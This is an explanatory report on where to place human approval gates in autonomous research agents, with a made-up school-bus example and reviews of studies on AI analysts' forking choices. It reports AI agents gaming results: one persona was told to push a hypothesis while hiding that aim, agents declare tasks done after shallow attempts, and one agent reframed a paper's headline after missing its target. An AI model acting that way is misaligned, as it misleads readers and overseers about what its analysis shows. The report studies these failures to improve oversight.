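# Human decision gates in autonomous research agents: where to place them and what they do for the reliability of empirical studies

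## What a research agent does and what a decision gate is

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several stages of an empirical study by running tools and code. It inspects data, picks a question, runs the analysis and writes up the answer. A run is one pass through those stages, whether it ends in a manuscript or stops early. A human decision gate, or gate, is a point where the run cannot continue until a person approves, changes or rejects something, such as the question, the list of observations to leave out, the statistical design or the finished paper. An automatic check uses code or another AI model, instead of a person, to test the run and can flag or block it.

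Some existing systems go from question to manuscript unattended. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that wrote 166 papers on AI topics with no human intervention during execution; people had to review a paper only before it went to outsiders. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) instead requires eight human approvals between the choice of topic and the final release. Most designs fall between these two. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses two gates, one at the question and one at publication. In *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), people choose the questions and can block any intermediate product.

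The social sciences have been slower to automate the whole research process. *AutoResearch AI*, a 2026 survey, rates strong autonomy there as rare. Still, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has produced 912 economics papers without human intervention. Li (2026) reports in *The Ideation Bottleneck* that published human papers won about 83 percent of head-to-head comparisons with these papers, as judged by an AI model.

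### An invented study, stage by stage

Suppose a county abolishes bus fares for school pupils in September 2018 while the neighbouring county keeps them. A research agent has attendance records for both counties. This example and all its numbers are made up.

The run starts with a data audit. The agent reads the files, lists the variables, counts the missing values and writes an inventory: 214 schools, 100 of them in the fare-free county, with absence rates for every term from 2014 to 2019. Zhu and Wang's pipeline audits first so that the agent will not propose a question that needs a variable nobody collected. But mistakes in the audit carry through to the later stages. Suppose 31 schools in the fare-free county changed their software in autumn 2018, and the new system recorded every absence rate that term as zero. If the agent accepts those zeros as real, the later stages will use data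 in which absence at 31 schools suddenly fell to zero, in the same county and term where the study is looking for an improvement.

Next, the agent drafts several candidate questions and settles on whether free travel reduced absence. It should then hand on an estimand, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that authors should define that quantity without reference to any statistical model. "Does free travel help attendance?" is too vague to be an estimand. A suitable one for this study is "the average change in the absence rate that free travel caused among pupils in the fare-free county in the school year 2018–19", which specifies the outcome, the people and the period.

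The agent then chooses its variables and its sample restrictions, the rules that determine which observations enter the analysis. It must decide whether to keep the 31 schools, whether to include pupils who live within walking distance and never took the bus, and whether to count absence through illness. Each of these is a fork, an analytic choice with two or more defensible options. Leaving out the walkers is reasonable, but it changes the estimand, since the answer then concerns bus users rather than all the county's pupils. The next stage receives a cleaned table, but may not receive the reasons for these choices. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses the term "silent decision" for a choice that is present in the code but missing from the write-up.

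Five forks with two options each allow 2⁵ = 32 different analyses, and ten allow 1,024. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination and reports all the results. A single run reports only one path or a few, and *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that prior beliefs can influence which paths an analyst explores and which result is published. Results can vary widely even when the estimand is fixed. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI analysts the same data, hypothesis and estimand, but let them choose how to clean the data, which control variables to include and which model to use. On a question about television news and political views, even the runs that passed an AI audit for validity differed on the direction of the effect.

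Back in the bus study, absence in the fare-free county fell from 8.0 percent to 6.5 percent. On its own that drop shows little, because absence might have fallen anyway. The agent needs an identification strategy, the argument and design by which a study claims that an association shows a causal effect. It would very likely pick difference-in-differences, which Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call arguably the most popular design of its type. Li found it in 74 percent of the Zurich project's machine-written papers, against 24 percent of the human ones. The method takes the change in the treated group and subtracts the change in a comparison group. In the neighbouring county absence fell from 7.0 percent to 6.4 percent, so the estimate is

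(6.5 − 8.0) − (6.4 − 7.0) = −0.9 percentage points.

The subtraction gives a causal effect only under the parallel trends assumption, which says that without the policy, absence would have changed by the same amount in both counties. *Beyond Parallel Trends*, a 2025 paper on causal inference, states it as E[ΔY(0) | G = g] = E[ΔY(0)] for every group g, where ΔY(0) is the change in the outcome that would have occurred without treatment. Nobody can observe that change in the fare-free county, because it did abolish fares. The agent can and should check whether absence moved together in the two counties from 2014 to 2018. But if the fare-free county also launched a truancy campaign in autumn 2018, the assumption fails even if the earlier trends match. The agent would not find the campaign in the attendance file, but someone who worked in the county's schools would know about it.

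During estimation, the agent turns the design into code, tables, an estimate of −0.9 and a confidence interval. Once it has seen a result, any later change to the sample or the model may be a reaction to that result. Pre-commitment means fixing a choice before seeing the results that depend on it, so it is no longer possible after estimation.

In the interpretation stage, the agent puts the numbers into sentences. It might write that free travel cut absence by about 12 percent, a drop of 0.9 percentage points from the 7.4 percent that the neighbouring county's trend would predict. It might also write that free public transport improves education, which nothing in the tables supports. At release, the manuscript reaches readers who saw none of the earlier stages. Jha and colleagues worry about this sequence, in which a weak idea leads to an invalid method, the method produces unreliable results,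 and a writing model polishes the claims based on them.

A paper at the end of such a chain can be reproducible, meaning that someone who runs the same code on the same data gets the same number, without being valid, meaning that the number answers the question. The bus study with its 31 false zeros, for example, gives the same wrong result, −0.9, every time. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports a real case of this gap. In five consecutive runs without research input from people, a reviewing model from a different family recomputed every first draft and still found problems of interpretation, which the agent then fixed. Because the reviewer was also an AI model, those are only the problems that a model could notice.

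### What defines a gate

"A human approved it" can describe many different arrangements. Four properties define a decision gate: its position in the pipeline, what the person is shown, whether the gate blocks the run or is only advisory, and what happens after a rejection.

A gate's position determines how much work it takes to fix a mistake and whether the person reviewing the study already knows the result. Someone who looks at the bus study right after the audit needs only a phone call to ask about the zeros. Raising the same question at release means redoing the sample, the estimates and most of the text.

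What the reviewer sees matters just as much. A reviewer who gets only the manuscript cannot catch a silent decision, but reading the full code and logs may take a day. Some information may also be worth withholding. The viewer that Balaji and colleagues built lets a reviewer inspect the forks and the evidence for each option, but hides how any single option would change the reported outcome, so that the reviewer has to judge the option on its merits instead of choosing it for the result it gives.

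A decision gate, unlike an invitation to comment, stops the work until a person decides whether it can continue. In Jha and colleagues' design, AI reviewers can make any recommendation, but only the person responsible for the manuscript can let the manuscript through. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets a person step in at any stage of a run. That may well improve the paper, but it is not a gate, because the run can finish without anyone looking at it.

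A rejection can lead to anything from a small repair to the end of the project. Jha and colleagues allow approval, approval with minor edits, revision and resubmission, or outright rejection. *AutoResearchClaw*, a 2026 system with 23 stages, includes a decision to proceed, refine or pivot. In *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) match the remedy to the fault. A hypothesis that lacks novelty can go back to the search for gaps in the literature, one that is infeasible gets a narrower task, and one with unacceptable ethical risks can be dropped. They also don't let a high score on one test make up for failure on another. If a rejection comes without instructions, the agent has to guess what was wrong and may only reword the paragraph that drew the objection.

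Gates also differ in when they occur relative to the action they govern. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common patterns in AI agents generally, and the 31 schools show how these patterns differ in research.

With approval before the action, the agent proposes to keep the schools and waits. The person calls one of them, hears about the software and says no. No estimate exists yet to sway the decision. But the run sits idle until somebody answers, and the person has to decide without knowing whether the choice matters.

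With review after the action, the agent runs the analysis both ways and reports −0.9 with the schools and −0.2 without them. This is far more informative, since it shows that most of the effect depends on one data problem. But the person also sees which result each option gives, so someone hoping for an effect can choose the option that produces one.

With escalation on a trigger, the agent works alone until a condition is met that requires a person to step in. Zhou and colleagues give sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as examples. These triggers would not necessarily catch the 31 schools, because the decision to keep them in the sample is easy to reverse, school-level absence rates are hardly sensitive, and an agent that has misread a zero may report high confidence. A useful trigger for research would have to be something else, such as a sharp change in the estimate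 when a few schools are dropped from the sample.

### Two meanings of "stopping point"

People who build these systems use "stopping point" for two events. One is a gate, where the run pauses and waits for a person. The other is the end of the agent's search, when it stops trying models and looking for data and treats what it has as the answer. A stopping rule determines when the search ends, possibly without any human involvement.

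The rule for stopping an agent is often just a budget. Zhou and colleagues list maximum step counts, cost limits and timeouts as standard features, and Bertran and colleagues capped each of their analysts at 250 messages or 60 minutes. Within the budget, the agent usually decides when it has done enough. Tang and colleagues note that current models often mark a long task as complete after a shallow attempt, so their system breaks each study into ordered steps and checks the output of each one.

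Stopping late can also do damage. If the agent keeps trying samples and models until the effect of free bus travel becomes statistically significant, the stopping rule has helped to produce the finding. A gate at release might not reveal this, because the manuscript may describe only the last attempt. A pipeline can therefore have many gates and still let the agent alone decide when to stop searching.

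### The two errors of a gate

The reviewer at a decision gate can approve an unsound study or block a sound one. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 studies reach a gate before release and 30 of them are unsound. The reviewer blocks 80 percent of the unsound studies and mistakenly blocks 10 percent of the sound ones. This stops 24 unsound studies and 7 sound ones, leaving 6 unsound and 63 sound studies to be released. The unsound share falls from 30 percent of the studies that reach the gate to about 9 percent of those released (6 out of 69).

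If the same person reviews runs from a better agent, with only 5 unsound runs in 100, the gate blocks 4 of those and 9 or 10 sound ones. Most of the blocked runs are now sound, even though the person's judgment is no worse than before. Whether a gate is worth having therefore depends on how often the runs that reach it are unsound, as well as on the reviewer's skill.

Resubmission raises the chance that an unsound study passes. If the study has a one-in-five chance each time, and the agent resubmits it after every rejection without fixing the flaw, its chance of passing within four attempts is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. This assumes that the decisions are independent. A person who remembers the earlier objection will be more likely to reject the study again, though one who is tired of seeing the same paper may be more likely to let it through.

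Releasing a bad study is also an easier error to discover than withholding a sound one. Readers can criticize a released study, rerun its code and perhaps get it retracted, but they never see a withheld study, meaning a run that a person at a gate declined to approve for release. Unless the pipeline records withheld studies and somebody later reviews a sample of them, nobody will find out how many were sound, and a gate that blocks far too much will look like one that works very well.

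## Who chooses the question

Zhu and Wang's HLER pipeline places one of its two human gates at the choice of question. After the data audit, a second agent profiles the data by computing summary statistics, patterns of missing values and correlations between pairs of variables. A language model then drafts candidate questions from the audit and the profile, and a screening agent scores each for feasibility. Finally, a researcher picks one, or rejects them all and asks for a new round under different constraints.

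The correlations in the profile help the model avoid hopeless questions, but they also give it some of the results before it drafts its hypotheses. If the profile of the bus data shows that absence rises with distance from the nearest stop, the model may propose that as a hypothesis, and a test on the same data will then seem to confirm it. A profile limited to single variables would avoid most of this problem.

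### What the data audit contributes

Zhu and Wang tested how much the audit and profile help. Across 14 runs on three datasets, including a long-running Chinese health survey and the UK Biobank, a model drafted questions with both documents in hand. For comparison, the same model drafted questions knowing only the dataset's name and the broad field of research. Two researchers judged each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. A question counted as feasible if it met three criteria:

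- The dataset contains the variables that the question needs.
- The proposed design fits the structure of the data. A study of change over time, for example, needs repeated observations.
- The pipeline's own statistical methods can answer it.

| | With audit and profile | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate questions | 79 | 82 |
| Feasible | 69 (87%) | 34 (41%) |
| Failed because a variable was missing | 4 | 20 |
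| Failed because the design did not fit the data | 6 | 17 |
| Other failures | 0 | 11 |

The 11 other failures presumably needed a method that the pipeline lacks. Whether a question meets that criterion depends as much on HLER as on the question. HLER can run ordinary regressions, fixed-effects models, difference-in-differences and event studies, but not, for instance, a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. A good question that needs such a design counts as infeasible here.

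The entire improvement in feasibility, from 41 to 87 percent, occurs before a person chooses a question. Every condition in the experiment included a human choice, so the results cannot show what the gate adds, though a later trial of 280 HLER runs tests the gates themselves. A careful person could have made up for a missing audit, because the model drafted about six questions per run. Even at 41 percent feasibility, all six would be infeasible only about 4 percent of the time if the failures were independent. But that person would have to check every candidate against the dataset's documentation, which is tedious work that code does well.

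### What a person can add

Zhu and Wang point out that a feasible question may be neither novel nor theoretically meaningful. In their own worked example, the agent drafted eight questions about rural women's work in China, seven of them feasible. The researcher chose the one that the system had ranked first, which asked whether education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women. That question has a more basic problem, because a gender gap can't be measured among women alone.

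The agent could not have measured a gap between women and men because its sample included only women. It instead estimated how education relates to type of occupation by comparing the same individuals across survey waves. This comparison draws only on people whose schooling changed between waves, and few adults go back to school. The reviewing agent later objected that occupation might influence education, but the confusion about what to estimate had been there from the start and had passed the audit, the screen and the human gate. A gate that required a written estimand would have been more likely to catch it.

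At this point, a person can judge whether the answer matters to anyone, set a sensible scope, and assess what the data can support. In the bus study, a county official might know that the council is about to decide whether to extend free travel to older pupils. That would make the effect on 16-year-olds far more useful than the average over all ages. It would also narrow the scope, so someone would have to check that the attendance file has enough pupils of that age.

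The best available evidence suggests that models are not yet a good substitute for human judges in this kind of ranking. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own recent preprints. They collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They also prompted other models to act as judges, and these models' scores correlated with the scientists' at no more than 0.35 for novelty, feasibility or the chance of being true. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. A screen built on such scores will let most weak ideas through. However, the judges were models from 2025, and current ones may do better.

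The shortlist may also have a gap. Bao and colleagues found that models rarely propose that an expected effect is absent. Human authors do so in only 0.8 percent of papers, but in about nine out of ten of those cases no model did. For the bus study, the missing candidate might be that free travel made no difference to absence, because the pupils who skip school could already afford the fare. A person who can only pick from the list can't choose it, so the gate should also let people add questions.

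Knowledge of the data is harder to supply on demand. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) describes a research agent for geographic data. In one study, the agent used old street-level photographs to measure how high the entrance floors of houses stand in a flood-prone New Jersey town. It took its list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map, and did not recognise that the map lacked part of the town's housing. The omission affected every later statistic. Someone who had used the map before might have known about the gap. The researcher overseeing the study stepped in about a dozen times, but the incomplete list was still used.

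### When the question changes during the run

Question drift occurs when a model reframes the research question, so a person may receive a paper about a different question from the one they approved. Zhou, Huang and colleagues warn that when code fails or a dataset is incomplete or unavailable, the model may look for another source, alter the analysis or even reframe the question.

Suppose the neighbouring county's attendance file won't download. The agent could stop, or it could continue by comparing pupils within the fare-free county who live near a bus stop with those who live far from one. The new analysis would still concern buses and absence, and the paper's title might not change. But the comparison has changed, so the agent has to defend the parallel trends assumption again for these two groups.

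NORA's study of small basins in the North Dakota prairie changed twice. The agent planned to test whether errors in elevation maps affect the mapping of these basins, and whether allowing for the errors helps predict where water collects. It first cut the study area from a river basin of 2,770 square kilometres to one small watershed, because the full area would have taken too long to process, and the researcher approved. Later, the results missed the target set in advance, a score above 0.40 for agreement with satellite observations of water. The scores were 0.16 on one set of observations and 0.25 on another. The agent then rebuilt the paper's contribution around three findings that the results supported, and the researcher approved that change too.

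Reducing the study area seems a reasonable way to save resources, and NORA did so before it ran the experiments. The second change is more worrying because it shifted attention from a test that had failed to findings that had held up, after the results were known. The final report included the null results, so readers can see what happened, but the new headline finding lacks the protection of pre-commitment.

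NORA has nine human checkpoints. The user answers an intake interview, selects an idea, authorises restricted or very large downloads and approves any use of synthetic data. Later, the user guides each round of automatic review, resolves blocked runs, approves a narrative report before the paper is drafted, approves certain diagrams and confirms submission. A change of question doesn't in itself trigger any of these checkpoints, so it reaches a person only if it coincides with one, as both changes in the prairie study did. Even at the checkpoint for selecting an idea, the user may not make the choice. In the prairie study, Zhou, Huang and colleagues credit the choice among ten candidate ideas to NORA and don't list it among the researcher's interventions.

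If the question changes, the question gate should reopen, because the person approved a particular estimand. What they knew about its relevance and data may not apply to a different one. Questions also drift in a predictable direction, because technical failures push the agent toward those it can answer with the files and code that happen to work. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript may never learn that the question changed.

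Agents adjust things constantly, so a pipeline that stops for every adjustment would hardly be autonomous. One workable rule would be to stop the run only if the outcome, population, period, treatment or comparison differs from the approved estimand. Fetching the same attendance file from a different server would need only a line in the log. An automatic check could make most of these comparisons if the approved estimand is written down. This suggestion is untested, and it would not catch a change of emphasis like the second one in the prairie study, where the analyses stayed the same but a different result became the headline. To catch that, the gate would also need to record which result was supposed to be the main one.

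### What agents pursue when people step back

The most detailed record of an agent choosing its own hypotheses comes from machine learning. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent redesign an image-recognition network over about ten weeks and roughly 100 experiments. People wrote the research brief and stepped in to make strategic changes, such as moving to a harder dataset, but the agent picked every hypothesis.

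On the first dataset, accuracy rose by 26.9 percentage points, and the first change the agent tried accounted for 21.4 of them. Accuracy had plateaued by the fourteenth hypothesis. The agent then tried 29 variations, six of which helped, by an average of 0.17 points each. It did not recognise that this line of work was exhausted, and it moved on only after people gave it access to the research literature and permission to make deeper changes to the code. The share of its proposals that changed code then rose from 5 to 76 percent. Near the end of the project, the agent called for a "fundamentally different operator family" in its notes, but its next proposal was another small variation.

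The agent also did not follow up several directions listed in the brief, such as training the network to imitate a larger one. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to their own workflow. The agent had to keep a change if it beat the current best design and discard it otherwise, and that rule rewards small, safe steps. Their explanation is plausible, but they had only a single run and no human researcher working on the same problem for comparison. If they are right, a long project needs a question gate both at the start and after a string of failures, so that someone can ask whether the line of inquiry is still worth pursuing.

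In November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues reported a much larger experiment that suggests something similar, in *A Society of AI Scientists*. According to Maier (2026) in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 936 agents in 35 laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. The human operators set the research topics, hardware and budgets, and the agents chose the questions within those topics. The operators were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers.

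The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new things without losing old ones. Only 20 percent of their 125 core studies on it introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90 percent of 166 human papers. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test environment that the agents had built themselves. The comparison favors the human papers, though, because they had all been accepted at major conferences, and nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way.

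A fairer comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. The human papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. But two AI models gave those ratings, and Bao and colleagues found that AI judges rate machine-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. The scientists' ratings did not show that preference. If the same bias applies to full papers, the real gap is wider than 0.39 points.

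In economics, Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, asked whether the Zurich project's agents write better papers on well-covered subjects. This is a question about how well agents perform on a topic, rather than which topics they prefer. Zampa took about 1.67 million economics abstracts, converted each into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how crowded the area around each paper is:

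S = (1/100) Σ exp((sⱼ − 1)/τ)

Here sⱼ is the similarity between the paper's abstract and its j-th nearest neighbour, the sum runs over the 100 nearest, and τ controls how quickly a neighbour's weight falls as similarity decreases. At τ = 0.1, a neighbour with similarity 0.9 has a weight of 0.37 and one with similarity 0.7 has a weight of 0.05.

Among 928 machine-written papers, an increase of one standard deviation in S was associated with 45 more points of Elo, the project's rating from head-to-head comparisons (95% interval 7 to 83). On the usual Elo scale, a 45-point lead gives a 56 percent chance of winning. For the 41 human papers, the estimate was 11 points (interval −34 to 56). Zampa suggests that agents do better where the literature, and probably their training data, is dense. An AI model judged these comparisons too, so it may have preferred familiar topics. The lack of a clear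 pattern among human papers counts somewhat against that explanation, but their interval is wide enough to include 45. Still, a paper on an unusual question chosen at the gate probably needs closer checking.

### The case for leaving the choice to the agent

People bring their own biases to a question gate. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and they cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the machine-generated hypotheses, regardless of how highly they rated them. The hypotheses from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as diverse as those of the human authors. A gate staffed by one senior researcher could therefore narrow a varied list.

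Taste in questions also seems to be partly learnable. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and its predictions matched their preferences better than one reviewer's ratings matched another's. Such a model could rank thousands of candidates consistently, but it would also reproduce the scientists' fondness for safe ideas because it learned from their ratings.

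Perhaps the strongest argument against a question gate is that choosing may no longer be necessary. An HLER run costs about a dollar and takes less than half an hour, so a pipeline could pursue all eight candidates instead of asking someone to pick one. However, someone might then pick among the finished results. If none of the eight effects is real and the tests are independent, each with a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one significant finding is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Publishing all eight results, with a correction for the number of tests, would solve this without a question gate, though someone would still have to review eight papers before release.

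## Sample restrictions, measures and models: the choices that move an estimate

Once a question has been approved, the agent still has to decide which observations to keep, how to measure the outcome and which model to fit. A single line of code at this stage can reverse a finding. In an invented example, 2,000 unemployed people apply for a training programme and a lottery gives half of them a place. A year later, 500 of the 1,000 people in the control arm have jobs and earn $20,000 each. In the treated arm, 500 people also earn $20,000 each, and another 100 have jobs that pay $10,000.

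| | Control arm | Treated arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Employed | 500 | 600 | +100 |
| Total earnings | 10,000 | 11,000 | +1,000 |
| Mean earnings per person | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Mean earnings per employed person | 20 | 18.3 | −1.7 |

A training programme assigned by lottery got 100 people into work and cut nobody's pay, but an agent that keeps only employed people in the sample will report that the programme lowered earnings by about 8 percent. The lottery made the treated and control arms comparable. The restriction undoes this because the programme changed who has a job, so the sample keeps 100 low earners in the treated arm but drops similar people from the control arm. The restriction sounds harmless because people without a job have no wage to study.

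A third possible answer is the effect on people who would work with or without training. If 500 of the treated workers would have found the same jobs without it, that effect is zero. This is a valid estimand, but filtering on employment doesn't recover it, because the data don't show which of the 600 would have had a job anyway.

Dropping everyone who was over 60 on the day of the lottery would be safe. It narrows the population, but training can't change anyone's age. For any sample restriction, the question is whether the treatment could have affected the variable it filters on. The code may not reveal this, because a filter on a column named "employed" looks the same whether the column records people's status before the lottery or a year after it.

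### How far apart AI analysts end up

Bertran and colleagues ran their AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets. Besides the television question, the analysts tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players and whether AI assistance slows programmers down. The runs used four language models from 2025 and five personas. The most sceptical persona suspected that the hypothesis was false, while the most aggressive was told to maximise the evidence for it and not to mention this in the report. An AI auditor read each full transcript and passed 3,303 runs, or 67 percent.

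The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed between those two personas by 34 percentage points on the television data and by 66 on the programming data. The auditor rejected 57 percent of the most aggressive persona's runs and 23 percent of the neutral persona's, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Few honest researchers would give an agent such instructions, though, and describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

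Agents can also disagree widely when nobody steers them toward a particular result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents the same trading records for a large American stock fund, covering 2015 to 2024. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed and chose its own measures. The middle half of the estimates for trading volume (the interquartile range) spanned 10.7 percentage points a year.

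The choice between measuring volume in dollars and in shares explained 95 percent of the variance in those volume estimates. Agents that counted dollars found that volume rose by about 6.1 percent a year, and agents that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6 percent. Within either group, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points. Both findings are right, because fewer shares changed hands at higher prices. The hypothesis didn't specify dollar or share volume, so each agent picked its own estimand.

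Volume was the extreme case. For the fund's quoted spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, one fork explained 88 percent of the variance. For two other hypotheses, the most important fork explained only 17 and 14 percent, so a gate on one choice would have left most of the disagreement in place. Some forks were also much less visible than the choice between dollars and shares. Among agents that measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, or how strongly one price change predicts the next, some kept the sign of the correlation and others took its absolute value. The median estimate was −0.6 percent a year for agents that kept the sign and +1.6 percent for those that used the absolute value.

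The agents' choices also depended on the model they ran on. Of the agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet model, 87 percent measured efficiency with autocorrelation, while every agent on its Opus model used the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with OpenAI models, 34 of 35 agents counted shares, compared with 60 of the original 150. A pipeline built on one model can therefore look consistent simply because that model tends to choose the same measure.

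Some options never came up. All 150 agents fitted a linear trend, whereas 58 percent of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions worked with relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have favored a trend. Even so, people at this gate should be able to add options, just as they should be able to add questions.

### When one choice decides a published result

Gao and Xiao then examined ten published studies from a management journal, which they call Papers A to J. For each paper, one agent listed the possible analytic choices, a second removed the invalid ones, and a third ran a grid of combinations of the rest. This produced 1,755 estimates. An estimate "survives" if it has the published sign and p < 0.05 under a significance test that the validating agent chose before any results existed. The survival rate was zero for two papers and reached 78 percent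 for one of Paper D's two outcomes. Estimates matched the published sign much more often than they reached significance.

Paper D, which studies a policy change, also contains a real version of the training example. Its interpretation relies on a subsample defined by a choice people made after the policy took effect. This restriction also removes nearly all the treated observations from after the change. The validating agent ruled the subsample out for the main analysis.

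The result in Paper E depended on which groups served as controls. Groups adopted a policy at different times, and Paper E compared new adopters with earlier ones. If a policy's effect grows over time, the earlier adopters are still changing because of it, and subtracting their change distorts the estimate. The same problem could arise if the fare-free county were compared with one that had abolished bus fares two years before. The published coefficient came entirely from comparisons with earlier adopters. Without them, 78 percent of 108 specifications had the opposite sign, and none was significant in the published direction.

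In Paper G, a cleaning rule made a smaller difference. The sample had a construction problem with several defensible repairs, which raised the p-value from the published 0.033 to between 0.051 and 0.098. But 95 percent of the specifications kept the published direction, and under a more conventional test the p-values for all the repaired versions stayed below 0.05. Readers who don't treat 0.05 as a strict cutoff would change their minds only a little.

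Paper A's effect was positive in all 216 specifications. It was significant in 58 percent of those using the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2 percent of those using the alternative definition. Paper A also controlled for variables measured after the treatment, which can bias an estimate just as filtering on them can. Without those controls, the typical estimate was about half the published one.

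The ten papers contained little or no information about many of the choices that mattered most. Five also made an explicit claim about robustness that their own data did not support, which could have falsely reassured a reviewer.

These survival rates don't show what share of published findings is wrong, because Gao and Xiao did not draw all ten papers at random and their test was often stricter than the original. A much broader project, *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), found that 72 percent of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction on reanalysis. That figure measures something different from the survival rates, since a full grid includes many combinations that a person doing a reanalysis might never try.

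### What happens when someone fixes the choices

If free choice causes the spread, one remedy is to make some of the choices in advance. Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025) tested this in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* by having 146 teams of human researchers estimate how DACA, an American programme for immigrants who had arrived as children, affected the chance of working full-time. Each team did the task three times, first with few constraints, then with a prescribed research design, and finally with the same design and a dataset the organisers had cleaned.

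| | Few constraints | Design fixed | Design fixed, data cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interquartile range of estimates (percentage points) | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Median estimate (percentage points) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Interquartile range of sample sizes | 295,187 | 29,144 | about 0 |
| Share of estimates that were significant | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The first two rows give more weight to more precise estimates.

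Prescribing the design increased the spread of the estimates, largely because many teams didn't follow it. Only 20 to 25 percent of teams applied the definition of the treated group exactly. Some included people who had arrived at age 16, though the instructions required arrival before 16. Four teams selected non-veterans instead of military veterans, probably because they misread a numeric code. The teams that followed the definition exactly tended to get larger estimates, closer to what most teams later found with the cleaned data. The second task therefore produced two clusters of answers.

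An agent may well follow such a definition more closely than a busy economist would. But a person who sets a sample restriction at a gate still needs evidence that the code applies it. The simplest evidence is a count of observations before and after each restriction, which code can compare with the expected number.

The cleaned data brought the middle half of the estimates closer together, but large outliers remained, and the fall in variance was not statistically significant. All the teams also did the three tasks in the same order, so practice might explain some of the improvement. Data cleaning plausibly causes a good deal of disagreement, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

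The median estimate nearly doubled between the first task and the last, so the teams did not converge on the answer that most of them had started with. The later estimate isn't necessarily wrong, since the organisers had defined the treated and comparison groups more narrowly and it may suit those groups better. But if the organisers had made a mistake in preparing the file, every team would have inherited it, and the teams' agreement would have hidden it.

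Disagreement over a choice was also a poor guide to its importance. Across 435 submissions, the teams used 333 different sets of control variables, yet the selection of controls had little effect on the estimates. A gate at the selection of controls would have stopped many runs to settle a choice that hardly mattered for this question.

### Finding the forks that matter

Placing gates sensibly requires knowing which forks, or analytic choices, arise in a pipeline. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE to identify them from the analysts' code. They applied it to 223 analyses of the soccer referee data, 204 by AI agents from Bertran and colleagues' experiment and 19 by human teams.

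A language model first breaks each script into separate decisions and merges the ones that do the same thing. It then groups rival options into forks. Two options belong to the same fork if a competent analyst could not do both in a single script. For example, dropping players without a skin-tone rating and filling in their missing ratings belong to the same fork. Clustering standard errors by referee belongs to a different fork, because an analyst can do it and also drop those players.

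This produced 317 forks, most of which only a few analyses reached. To find the contested ones, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of analyses that took option i, with "never reached this fork" counted as an option. An even split between two options gives N = 2, while a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. A fork counted as pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and N was above 1.5. Only 17 forks met both conditions.

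They also estimated which analytic choices were associated with a verdict that referees were biased. The method for calculating standard errors mattered most, followed by the overall choice of model and the treatment of players with no skin-tone rating. These choices explained 49 percent of the variation in verdicts in the analyses used to fit their model, but only 29 percent in held-out analyses. Nobody had assigned the choices at random, so an effect attributed to one choice may be due to another that usually accompanies it.

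A list of analytic decisions can also leave out whatever makes the estimates vary. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), 15 such decisions explained 22 percent of the variance within runs by OpenAI's Codex agent, but only 1 percent within runs by Anthropic's Claude Code.

Combinations of choices may account for some of what such lists miss. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents studied whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and produced 4,392 specifications that passed an AI review. The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country leaned strongly towards a negative effect, while those that used the number arriving leaned towards a positive one. No single choice separated the positive results from the negative ones, but a model given all the choices ranked a random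 positive result above a random negative one 92 percent of the time. Testing forks one at a time could therefore overlook choices that matter only in combination.

The list of choices should start from the code. In the referee analyses, 7 to 9 percent of decisions were silent, though the rate roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. Bertran and colleagues' own list of choices for the same data omitted 60 percent of the most common decision points that ForkSCOPE found.

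### A rule for placing the gate

An analytic choice should have a human gate if its options give materially different answers and the agent lacks the knowledge to choose between them. The agent only needs to log a choice that hardly changes the answer. When a choice changes the answer a lot but a well-established rule settles it, code can apply the rule more reliably than a tired reviewer.

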